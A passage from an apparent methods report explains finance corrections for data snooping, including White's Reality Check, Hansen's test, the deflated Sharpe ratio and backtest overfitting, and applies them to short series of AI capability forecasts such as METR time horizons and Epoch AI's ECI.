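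An average date can mislead when the curves differ this much. Halfway between December 2029 and July 2032 is March 2031, which is unlikely under either curve. There is no average date if one of the curves never reaches the threshold. Probabilities for fixed dates avoid both problems. By the end of 2033, all three of Moss's rising curves have almost certainly reached 125 years, while the S-curve almost never does. Using the same data, a forecaster who gives the S-curve a weight of 10% should therefore put the chance of a 125-year horizon by then at about 90%, and one who gives it 40% should put it at about 60%.

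## Finance tests that correct for the number of fits tried

Statisticians and financial economists have developed several methods to test whether the best of many fits, such as Epoch AI's eight curves, could have ranked first by luck. Most of these methods evaluate trading rules or forecasts of share prices. Here, a *candidate* is any version an analyst tries, whether a trading rule or a forecasting formula.

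### Corrections that need only p-values

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. An analyst who tests a single candidate usually accepts it when p is below 0.05. The simplest correction for K candidates is Bonferroni's, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/K. This keeps the chance of at least one false finding, the *familywise error rate*, at 5% or less.

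Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes accepts more findings. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Romano and Wolf (2003), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, explain that both methods can still be far too strict because the methods guard against the worst possible relationship between the tests. Identical tests, for example, need no correction at all.

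The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all those the analyst accepts. The analyst ranks the K candidates from smallest p-value to largest, finds the largest rank j whose p-value is at most 0.05 × j/K, and accepts every candidate up to that rank. This works for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. A stricter version, Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli (BHY), works for tests related in any way and divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

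Five invented p-values show how much the choice matters:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |
| **Accepted** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **1** |

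Someone about to put all their money into one strategy has good reason to control the familywise error rate, but someone listing strategies for further study can tolerate a few mistakes. According to Koshiyama and Firoozye, the finance researchers Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu recommend BHY because limiting the rate of false discoveries is more reasonable in finance than trying to avoid every one. However, a 5% false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, and the candidates that barely made the list are more likely than that to be false.

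Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu also proposed a stricter test for new *factors*, characteristics such as a company's size that supposedly predict which shares will earn more. The usual test requires a t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, of about 2. They concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3 to allow for the number of factors researchers had already tried. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) cites a later study that retested 452 published patterns in share returns. Of these, 65% failed at the ordinary threshold of 1.96 and 82% failed at 2.78, which allowed for multiple tests, so most of the failures did not depend on the correction.

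Harvey and Liu also shrink the estimate, and they call the reduction a haircut. The analyst corrects the p-value for the number of trials, then finds the smaller t-statistic that would give the corrected p-value in a single test. With 20 independent trials, a t-statistic of 2 shrinks to 0.5, one of 3 to 1.9, and one of 5 to 4.4. The weakest result loses three quarters of its size and the strongest only an eighth, so a flat discount on every backtest, such as 50%, would reduce weak results too little and strong ones too much.

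### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test that takes account of how the candidates are related. The analyst chooses a benchmark, such as a forecast that always predicts the average return, and a measure of loss, such as the squared error. The test has four steps:

1. For each candidate k and each period t, compute d(k, t) = loss of the benchmark − loss of the candidate. A positive difference means that the candidate predicted better.
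2. Average the differences over all n periods to get m(k), and compute V = √n × the largest m(k).
3. Draw periods at random, with replacement, to make an artificial history of the same length, using the same periods for every candidate. Compute the new averages m\*(k), and then V\* = √n × the largest value of m\*(k) − m(k). Repeat 500 or 1,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of the V\* values that are larger than V.

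Subtracting m(k) in the third step removes each candidate's advantage over the benchmark, so the V\* values show how large the best result would get by luck alone. Using the same periods for every candidate preserves the relationships between candidates. Two nearly identical candidates do well or badly in the same artificial histories, so adding the second hardly changes the largest value.

Neighboring periods may also be related, so White draws randomly sized runs of consecutive periods. The method assumes that the differences behave similarly throughout the history, and its p-values are accurate only when the history is long.

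White's example forecast the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index. White formed every combination of three from 29 indicators popular with traders, which gave 3,654 candidates to test on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. The best of them predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. If White had tested only that candidate, the p-value would have been 0.0036, but the Reality Check gave 0.204. When the forecasts were judged by squared error instead, the p-value rose from 0.107 to 0.367.

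Bonferroni's correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654, giving the maximum p-value of 1. The Reality Check was much milder because many of the forecasts were nearly the same. It raised 0.0036 to 0.204, as about 63 independent trials would, and 0.107 to 0.367, as about four would. These trial counts are rough because White used only 500 artificial histories, but they show that the same 3,654 candidates can amount to very different numbers of independent trials depending on the measure of loss.

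The set of candidates has to include everything that people tried before they settled on the ones under test. A famous trading rule, for example, has already been selected from the many that other people tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White therefore expanded an earlier study's set of 26 rules to represent the wider range from which those rules came. They then ran the Reality Check on the expanded set, using 100 years of daily Dow Jones prices.

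### Poor candidates, several winners and no benchmark

In its third step, the Reality Check treats every candidate as exactly as good as the benchmark, even one that was plainly worse. Suppose an analyst tries 100 independent, equally noisy candidates. One is 2.5 standard errors better than the benchmark and the other 99 are far worse. The test compares 2.5 with the largest of 100 random draws and gives a p-value of 0.46. Without the 99 bad candidates, the p-value would have been 0.006. Anyone who wanted to show that nothing beats the benchmark could do it by adding enough bad candidates.

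Peter Hansen's *test for superior predictive ability* (2005) largely fixes this with two changes. It divides each average difference by its standard error, so that one very noisy candidate can't dominate the maximum. It also keeps candidates that did clearly worse than the benchmark worse in the artificial histories, so they seldom produce the largest value there. The cutoff for "clearly worse" is √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, or 1.95 for White's 758 days. If all 99 hopeless candidates fell well below it, the p-value in the example would drop back to nearly 0.006. Candidates that are only slightly worse than the benchmark still count in full, so adding many of them weakens the test.

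Both tests concern only the best candidate. Romano and Wolf give the example of an economist who wants to know whether any investment fund beats the S&P 500, and a financial adviser who wants to know which funds do. Their stepwise method is for the adviser. The analyst uses a bootstrap like White's to find the threshold that the largest difference would exceed by luck 5% of the time, and accepts every candidate whose difference is above it. The analyst then removes those candidates, computes a new threshold from the rest, and repeats this until no more pass.

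Later thresholds are lower because fewer candidates remain, but the difference can be small. With 100 independent candidates, the first threshold is 3.28 standard errors, and if 40 pass, the next is 3.14. Romano and Wolf's error guarantee is also stronger than White's. It holds for any mixture of good and bad candidates, while White proved only that the Reality Check limits false findings when no candidate beats the benchmark.

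Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason developed the *model confidence set* (2011) for cases with no natural benchmark. Here "model" means any forecasting method. The analyst first tests whether all the candidates are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the analyst drops the worst one and tests the rest again, repeating until the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. In long histories, the final set contains the best candidate at least 95% of the time.

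Koshiyama and Firoozye note that the set shrinks as the data become more informative. This helps prevent naming a winner too soon. But a candidate can stay in the set because there is too little data to eliminate it, and if all the candidates are bad, the set will contain only bad ones.

### The best of N worthless strategies

David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and their coauthors start from the result that a search through worthless strategies would produce. They measure performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. If the true annual Sharpe ratio is zero, an estimate from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give this approximation for the best of N independent strategies that are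 all worthless:

expected best Sharpe ratio = K(N)/√y

K(N) = (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 45 trials on five years of data, the two normal points are 2.01 and 2.40, so

K(45) = 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24

and 2.24/√5 is 1.00. An investor would normally find an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years attractive. A single worthless strategy would reach it only 1.3% of the time, but the best of 45 reaches it on average.

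Bailey and colleagues write that an analyst who tries more than 45 versions of a strategy on five years of data is almost guaranteed to find a worthless one with an annualized Sharpe ratio of at least 1. That overstates the risk, because the best of 45 worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of about 1 only on average and often falls below it. The chance that at least one of the 45 reaches 1 is about 44%, which is still high.

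Solving the formula for y gives the *minimum backtest length*, the number of years at which the best worthless strategy is expected to show no more than a chosen Sharpe ratio:

minimum length = (K(N)/chosen Sharpe ratio)²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is about two years after seven trials, five years after 45 and 10.6 years after 1,000. It grows fastest over the first few trials and slowly after that. Bailey and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound, 2 × ln N divided by the square of the chosen Sharpe ratio, where N is the number of trials. This bound is quite loose, giving 7.6 years for 45 trials instead of five. They treat the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfitted.

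The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014, applies the same idea to one selected strategy. The threshold it has to beat is

SR₀ = √(variance of the Sharpe ratios of all trials) × K(N)

and the deflated Sharpe ratio is a number between 0 and 1:

DSR = Z((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²))

Z is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and SR is the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio. Both SR and SR₀ are per-period figures. The second square root corrects for returns that are lopsided (skewness g₃) or have unusually many extreme values (kurtosis g₄). Analysts commonly require a DSR of at least 0.95.

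Suppose the best of the 45 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over the five years, and its returns are close to normal. That ratio is 3.4 standard errors above zero but only 1.1 above the threshold of 1.00, so the strategy's DSR is about 0.87 and it fails the test. It would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.74 to pass.

A DSR of 0.95 is a very strict standard. An ordinary 5% test would require a Sharpe ratio of only about 1.37, which the best of 45 worthless strategies reaches 5% of the time. The best of them reaches 1.74 only about 0.2% of the time. The DSR is stricter because it tests whether a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above what luck would be expected to produce, which is much harder than being above zero. A reader who mistakes a DSR of 0.95 for an ordinary 5% test will underestimate how many real strategies it rejects.

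The threshold also depends on the spread of the trials, which an analyst can influence. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, shows that adding a mediocre trial usually lowers the threshold, because it reduces the measured spread faster than it raises K(N). One average trial changes the threshold by a proportion of about

−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

After 100 trials, each extra trial with an unremarkable result lowers the threshold by 0.4%. An automated search that optimizes for passing the test could therefore help a strategy pass by running many variants of it with unremarkable results. Gençay's two defenses are a minimum variance, fixed in advance, and a threshold that can never fall during the search.

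### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues also developed a test of the selection procedure. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the chance that the candidate with the best past result turns out worse than the median candidate on other data. Analysts estimate it by *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*:

1. Divide the history into an even number of equal blocks.
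2. Take every possible way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 splits, and sixteen give 12,870.
3. In each split, find the candidate that did best in the chosen half, and rank it among all the candidates in the other half.
4. Count the share of splits in which it ranks below the median.

If the candidates are equally worthless, the share should usually be around one half, because the winner's past result gives no information about its future rank. A share near zero means that the candidates that did best in one part of the history also tended to do well in the rest. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the returns, but it requires the full history of every candidate.

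Koshiyama and Firoozye object that many splits choose a candidate on later blocks and test it on earlier ones, which breaks chronological order. They also object that the splits share most of their blocks with one another, so 12,870 splits amount to far fewer than 12,870 independent tests.

Another weakness is that the estimated probability of overfitting approaches 100% when all the candidates have nearly the same full-period results, even if they are all good and the choice among them hardly matters. This follows from a proof by Bailey and colleagues that if two candidates are equally volatile and have the same average return over the whole period, the one that did better in the first half must have done worse in the second.

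### How many trials there really were

Most of these formulas assume independent trials, but an analyst who adjusts one strategy a hundred times does not run a hundred independent trials. Bailey and colleagues provide a good example, though they don't present it as one. They generated 1,000 days of random prices, so no trading rule could have a real advantage, and searched 8,800 monthly rules that varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the chance that its true value was below zero at less than 1%.

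If the 8,800 rules had been independent, their best Sharpe ratio over about four years should have been around 1.9. A value of 1.27 is typical of the best of about 100 independent trials. The estimate of 100 is rough because it comes from one random series, but a number well below 8,800 makes sense because many of the rules are similar. For example, a rule that buys on the 11th day of the month and holds for four days overlaps heavily with one that holds for five.

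The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would have the same effect. One estimate is Kish's formula, in which ρ is the average correlation between pairs of trials:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Others use principal component analysis or related methods to estimate how many separate patterns lie behind the results. The estimates can differ considerably. Gençay reports that a hundred trials in an automated search amounted to 6 to 8 effectively independent series of returns, but Kish's formula gave typical values from 14 to 32 for searches of about that length. K(N) is 1.4 for seven trials, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100, so the difference does change the threshold, but only to a limited extent.

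Using an effective number of trials can also correct for correlation twice. If 100 worthless trials all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, Kish's formula gives an effective number of 2. The best of two independent trials is expected to be 0.56 standard errors above zero, but the best of these 100 is expected to be about 1.8 above, the same as for 16 independent trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio gives the right threshold here with the full count of 100, because the correlation has already reduced the measured spread of the trials. Replacing 100 with 2 as well would set the threshold far too low. If the trials were instead ten groups of ten identical copies, the spread would hardly shrink, and the right number would be 10. The Reality Check and its successors avoid the problem because they resample all the candidates together.

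No method can correct for trials that nobody reported. White illustrates this with an old swindle, as do Bailey and colleagues. A fraudster tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats the split among only those who received the correct forecast. Of 10,240 people, ten will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. They cannot detect the fraud from their own letters, because the evidence is in the letters sent to everyone else.

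Readers of a published backtest that does not report the number of trials are in the same position. Holding back some data does not solve the problem if the analyst can try again after a failure. A penalty for extra parameters, such as AIC's, does not solve it either, because it does not account for the other specifications the analyst tried.

White proposed a way for separate researchers to share one correction. A later researcher can continue an earlier search without seeing the earlier candidates if both use the same data, benchmark and random draws, and if the first researcher passes on V and the list of V\* values. This requires cooperation from people who may be competitors. Bailey and colleagues praise a cleaner solution, in which the analyst announces a strategy publicly and reports its performance over the next six months. The number of earlier trials then doesn't matter, provided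 that the analyst announced only one strategy.

### Searches with planted effects

On real prices, nobody knows which strategies truly work, so a test that rejects almost everything may be wise or merely strict. Researchers can find out by planting real effects in artificial data. Zheng did this for a *gate*, a set of criteria that a strategy must meet before anyone adopts it. Each simulated search had 40 candidates, of which five had a real edge, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. The gate required a DSR of at least 0.95, a positive average return in at least three of four subperiods, a positive average without the best five days, and a minimum sample size. Zheng compared it with simply choosing the highest Sharpe ratio, over 400 searches at each strength of the real effects:

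| t-statistic of the real effects | Highest Sharpe ratio: choices that were false | Gate: searches that accepted a strategy | Gate: acceptances that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the gate eliminates false discoveries when effects are weak. The top row doesn't support this, since 40% of the acceptances were false, though there were only about seven acceptances. The second row is more convincing, because the gate accepted about 19 strategies and all of them were real. If the gate had accepted strategies with the highest Sharpe ratio at random, the chance of no errors would have been about 1 in 200. When effects were strong, there were almost no errors for the gate to prevent. Simulations built on the prices of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds gave a similar pattern.

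Planting effects also exposed a mistake in an early version, in which Zheng applied the criteria to total returns without subtracting the market return. Market movements were about three times as volatile as each strategy's own part of the return, and the gate rejected every strategy, including real ones with a t-statistic of 4. After Zheng subtracted the market return, the gate accepted a real strategy in 98% of searches at that strength. On real data, the same rejections would have looked like a sign that there was nothing to find.

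Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, tested a score that combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, Hansen's test and two other checks. They developed it for Minerva, a trading platform that uses it. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real edge above a worthless one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone, so the other four checks added almost nothing to the ranking. On real market data that they had set aside, the score had no significant relationship with later results. This was a weak test of the score, because few strategies in those data seemed to have any lasting edge.

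Gençay corrected for the number of trials during the search itself. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, proposed and revised trading strategies, usually about a hundred per search, and a strategy counted as a discovery only if it beat a threshold that depended on all the trials so far. Of 37 searches with the threshold, 36 ended without a discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. None of the selected strategies, with or without the threshold, had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data. The threshold's rejections therefore look reasonable, but Gençay planted no real effects in the data, so the study can't measure how many real strategies the threshold would have rejected.

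### Real effects that the corrections discard

In Zheng's second row, choosing the highest Sharpe ratio in each of 100 searches finds about 76 real strategies and 24 false ones, while the gate finds about five real ones and no false ones. If every real strategy earns the same amount, the gate is worth using only if a false one loses at least about three times that amount. This threshold applies when one candidate in eight is real, as in these simulations. If real effects were rarer, the gate would look better.

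Evidence also suggests that many published effects in finance are partly real. Zheng cites a study by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff of 97 published predictors of share returns. Returns from using these predictors were 26% lower outside the period the original researchers studied, and 58% lower after publication. If the whole 26% came from data snooping, about three quarters of the average return would still be genuine. The larger drop after publication may be partly due to investors trading on the research. Reducing the estimated returns would have been more accurate than treating all 97 predictors as worthless, which would have discarded a lot of useful information.

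Part of the loss comes from using a stricter test than the problem requires. Zheng's gate included a DSR threshold of 0.95, which is much harder to pass than a 5% test for the best of 40 candidates, and Zheng did not try other thresholds. An analyst can recover some real effects by controlling the false discovery rate instead, or by using a bootstrap that accounts for how the candidates are related. A strategy that fails the test also need not be rejected. Zheng distinguishes between strategies that the evidence counts against and strategies with too little data to judge, and most weak but real effects belong in the second group.

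The remaining loss comes from having too little data. White argues that a search can still detect a real relationship, because a longer history strengthens the evidence for it, while the threshold for ruling out luck stays bounded if the analyst limits the set of candidates. Likewise, in the Quandt–Andrews test, a longer series adds possible break dates but still makes a real break easier to detect. In Zheng's simulations, the gate accepted a strategy in 4.7% of searches when the t-statistic of a real effect was 1.44, and in 60% when it was 2.87. Four times as many days of data would produce that increase in the t-statistic. Analysts of frontier AI models can't get four times as much data, as analysts of daily prices often can.

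## Applying the corrections to a short AI series

White's Reality Check compares many candidates with one benchmark over the same set of dates. The arithmetic works for AI trends too, once each part of the trading problem has a counterpart:

| Trading | AI trend forecasting |
|---|---|
| Trading rule | Specification |
| Trading day | Forecast date |
| Return above the benchmark | Reduction in forecast error compared with the benchmark |
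| Benchmark return | Forecast from the long-run exponential, or from a random walk with drift |
| All the rules anyone tried | All the specifications anyone tried |

At each forecast date, the analyst fits every specification to the data available by then, forecasts the frontier six months later, and computes

d(k, t) = size of the benchmark's miss − size of specification k's miss

A positive number means the specification predicted better than the benchmark. All specifications must forecast the same quantity. An analyst who wants to include both the ECI and time horizons can divide each miss by the benchmark's typical miss on that measure.

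The list of candidates is harder to carry over to AI forecasting. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that the Reality Check and Hansen's test both assume the researcher knows how many candidates there were, when in practice each attempt often depends on the results of the last. AI forecasters also often base each attempt on earlier results, which makes their candidates hard to count too.

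### Choosing a benchmark

A natural benchmark for share prices is the forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's, and it is hard to beat. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), two kinds of neural network did slightly worse than this forecast over 966 trading days of the S&P 500.

The equivalent forecast for AI, no growth, is far too easy to beat. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a no-growth forecast misses by 7 points after six months. A forecast of any growth rate between 0 and 28 points a year would miss by less, so an analyst could predict almost twice the true rate and still pass the test.

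The long-run exponential is a better benchmark than a random walk with drift, because most disputes are about whether growth has departed from the exponential. The exponential forecast extends a line fitted to all the data so far, while the random walk starts from the latest record and adds the average past growth. The two forecasts differ most after a surprisingly strong AI model, because the random walk carries the whole surprise forward and the exponential forecast falls back toward the old line.

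The harder benchmark to beat can depend on the forecast horizon. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compares a long-run trend curve for the price of Bitcoin with a random walk with drift. The random walk was more accurate one month ahead, but less accurate than the trend curve 12, 18 and 24 months ahead. An analyst should therefore fix the horizon in advance, as Epoch AI did.

### The closest published test

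No published study seems to have applied the Reality Check, Hansen's test or the Diebold–Mariano test to forecasts of AI capability. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard way to compare two forecasts, divides the average difference in their errors by its standard error. Epoch AI computed the kind of forecast errors these tests use, but compared the curves informally.

The closest thing to a search-corrected test is in *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing power that human experts and an AI model need to reach the same result. The researchers looked for a break in the trend across 17 frontier AI models by trying every release date with at least three models on each side and keeping the largest F statistic. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series, each made by adding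 randomly drawn errors to a single straight line.

The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series gave a value that high. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. On a second measure, the quality of the final result within a fixed budget, the largest F was 7.2 and the p-value was 0.12.

The second result shows why a short series needs its own critical value. The break adds two coefficients, so an F of 7.2 corresponds to a Wald statistic of 14.4. That exceeds the threshold of about 11.7 in Andrews's table, so an analyst who relied on the table would have reported a break in both measures.

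The researchers also let the break date vary when they estimated the new doubling time. With the date fixed at GPT-5.2's release, the 95% interval was 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they searched for the date again in every resample, the interval widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months. They found the same date in only 48% of the resamples.

The test gives good evidence that the first trend is not a single straight line, but not that it changed suddenly. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that a break test on a long enough series will almost certainly reject a straight line when growth accelerates smoothly. The test measures how well lines fit the past, whereas a Reality Check on forecasts would measure how well they predicted later AI models.

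### A Reality Check by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst compares three curves with a straight line at six forecast dates, six months apart. The table gives the size of each forecast error in doublings of the time horizon, with the improvement over the straight line in brackets.

| Date | Straight line | Quadratic | Hyperbola | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 (+0.3) | 0.2 (+0.4) | 0.8 (−0.2) |
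| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 (+0.1) | 0.4 (−0.1) | 0.2 (+0.1) |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0.3 (+0.1) | 0.6 (−0.2) |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 (−0.1) | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.3 (−0.1) |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 (+0.4) | 0.3 (+0.5) | 1.2 (−0.4) |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.4 (+0.3) | 0.4 (+0.3) | 1.0 (−0.3) |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **1.8 (+1.2)** | **2.0 (+1.0)** | **4.1 (−1.1)** |

The quadratic did best, with a total improvement of 1.2 doublings. To see how often luck would do as well, the analyst can flip signs instead of drawing dates at random as White did. If no curve is really better or worse than the line, an improvement of 0.3 at some date was as likely as a deterioration of 0.3. The analyst therefore goes through these steps:

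1. For each date, either keep the three differences in that row or reverse the signs of all three together. Six dates give 2⁶ = 64 patterns.
2. For each pattern, add up the three columns and keep the largest total.
3. The p-value is the share of the 64 patterns whose largest total is at least 1.2.

Flipping a whole row at once keeps the curves' results related, as White's resampling does. Seven patterns reach 1.2:

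| Dates with reversed signs | Quadratic | Hyperbola | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual result) | **1.2** | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | **1.4** | **1.4** | −0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | **1.2** | **1.6** | −1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | −1.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.0 | **1.2** | −0.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.8 | **1.4** | −0.7 |
| All except 2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | **1.3** |

The quadratic reaches 1.2 in three patterns, so an analyst who tested only that curve would report a p-value of 3/64, or 0.047. The corrected p-value is 7/64, or 0.109. Bonferroni's correction would give 9/64, or 0.141, because it doesn't account for the overlap between the quadratic and the hyperbola. The last row comes entirely from the S-shaped curve, which did worst in the actual data. Hansen's cutoff would remove that curve and lower the p-value to 6/64, or 0.094.

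### The smallest possible p-value

The actual result is always one of the patterns, so the p-value can never be smaller than one divided by the number of patterns. This limit matters a great deal in AI series because they have so few separate dates. Forecasts made in January and February for six months ahead share five months of outcomes, so only windows that do not overlap count as separate tests.

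Epoch AI made its first forecasts of time horizons with data up to January 2024 and published in April 2026, which leaves room for four complete six-month windows. The other three measures started later:

| Measure | First forecast | Complete windows by April 2026 | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | 1/16 (0.063) |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | 1/8 (0.125) |
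| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | 1/8 (0.125) |
| WeirdML | January 2025 | 2 | 1/4 (0.25) |

None of these can reach 0.05, even before correcting for the number of curves. A curve that predicted every record exactly would still get a p-value of 0.063 on time horizons. A two-sided test, which also counts equally strong results in the opposite direction, would double the limits.

With six windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. Bonferroni's correction for eight curves raises it to 0.125, or to 0.109 if the straight line is the benchmark and only seven curves compete with it. The joint test in the example doesn't multiply by the number of curves, so it could still reach 0.016, but only if the best curve beat the line in every window and no other pattern could give any curve as large a total.

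The fifth window for time horizons ended in July 2026, so a test of one curve chosen in advance could now reach a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. With eight windows, the lowest possible Bonferroni-corrected p-value for eight curves would also be 0.031, but the eighth window doesn't end until January 2028. An analyst could get eight windows sooner by using three-month windows, but the curves differ much less after three months, so each window would provide less evidence about which one is right.

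### What the sign-flip test assumes

*Inference on quantile processes with a finite number of clusters* (2023) explains why the signs of whole groups of results can be flipped together. If the groups are independent and their values are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, the flipped data have the same distribution as the original data, even if some groups are noisier than others. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that with a fixed, small number of groups, the symmetry has to hold in the sample itself, because there are too few groups to rely on large-sample theory.

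AI forecasts probably violate both conditions to some extent. Most windows contain only modest surprises, but a window with a breakthrough, such as the first reasoning models, can produce a very large difference, so the distribution of differences may be lopsided. Successive forecasts also reuse most of the same data, so a line that is too flat in one window because growth has just sped up will probably be too flat in the next.

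The Diebold–Mariano test has no such limit on its p-value, because its usual form assumes that the average difference follows a normal distribution. That assumption is weakest when there are few forecasts. *ForeComp* (2026) reports that the usual version can reject equal accuracy much too often in short samples, mainly because it is hard to estimate how the errors are related over time. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), 44 forecasts were too few for a stable answer, as one comparison was significant at the 5% level under one setting for how long the errors stay related, but not under shorter ones.

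The Bitcoin results need the same caution. The trend curve's advantage 24 months ahead was significant at the 5% level, based on 11 forecast dates. Eleven non-overlapping two-year windows would take 22 years, and Bitcoin has existed only since 2009, so the windows must overlap heavily. The test corrects for the overlap, but such corrections work worst in short samples.

Failing to reject equal accuracy does not show that the curves are equally good. With four windows, the sign-flip test cannot reject at the 5% level whatever the data are. Six windows make rejection possible, but the test still has little power. Suppose a curve has an 80% chance of beating the line in each window, and the analyst counts wins. Only six wins out of six are significant, which happens 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time, so the test misses the better curve about three times in four. Even with 966 days of data, the S&P 500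 study attributes the insignificant difference between the neural networks and the simple forecast to a lack of statistical power and does not conclude that they are equally accurate.

### Why 13 records are fewer than 13 observations

The frontier series is nominally longer than four or six windows. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, but these entries contain less information than 13 unrelated measurements would.

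The series is a running maximum, so if one AI model gets a high score by luck, the next few may fail to beat it and be left out, even if they are better. An error in one record therefore affects which AI models appear after it. Many of the steps are also small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval is 3.6 points wide. From o1 onward, every record's interval overlaps with the next one's, excluding GPT-5, which has no interval because its score is fixed at 150 to set the scale.

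The AI models are also related to each other. OpenAI made 10 of the 13, and some of them are close variants, such as o3 and o3-pro, so a change in OpenAI's training methods can move several neighboring points at once. There is even more duplication among models outside the frontier. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) starts with 421 tested configurations of AI models, but only 89 distinct models with complete data remain after merging the variants. Merging barely changed that study's main predictive result, but an analyst has to check this each time.

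Measurement errors come from shared tasks. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian treat the family, not the task or the attempt, as the unit when they calculate uncertainty. *TasteVal* has only eight tasks, and its error bars are wide mainly because results differ so much between tasks.

How much these shared errors matter depends on what the analyst wants to know. Errors that affect every AI model equally leave the slope unchanged, and METR notes that comparisons between AI models are somewhat more certain than the individual error bars suggest. Errors shared only by neighboring AI models are more harmful because they can look like a bend in the trend. For example, a few unusually easy long tasks would help all the newest AI models and none of the old ones.

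Several benchmarks can show the same spurious acceleration. Epoch AI reported that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. But the two measures cover many of the same AI models, and training aimed at programming and mathematics could speed up both even if broader abilities did not improve faster. METR's measure therefore provides some support, but much less than an independent one would.

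### The record holder's luck

Selecting the best score introduces its own bias, the *winner's curse*. The AI model with the highest measured score is usually good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its score would tend to fall on a new test.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with programs that try to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. One program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 independent programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. They argue that the best observed score is a biased estimate of what the best program can do, even if nobody overfitted or reused the test data. As with related tests, luck raises the best score less when the programs are related.

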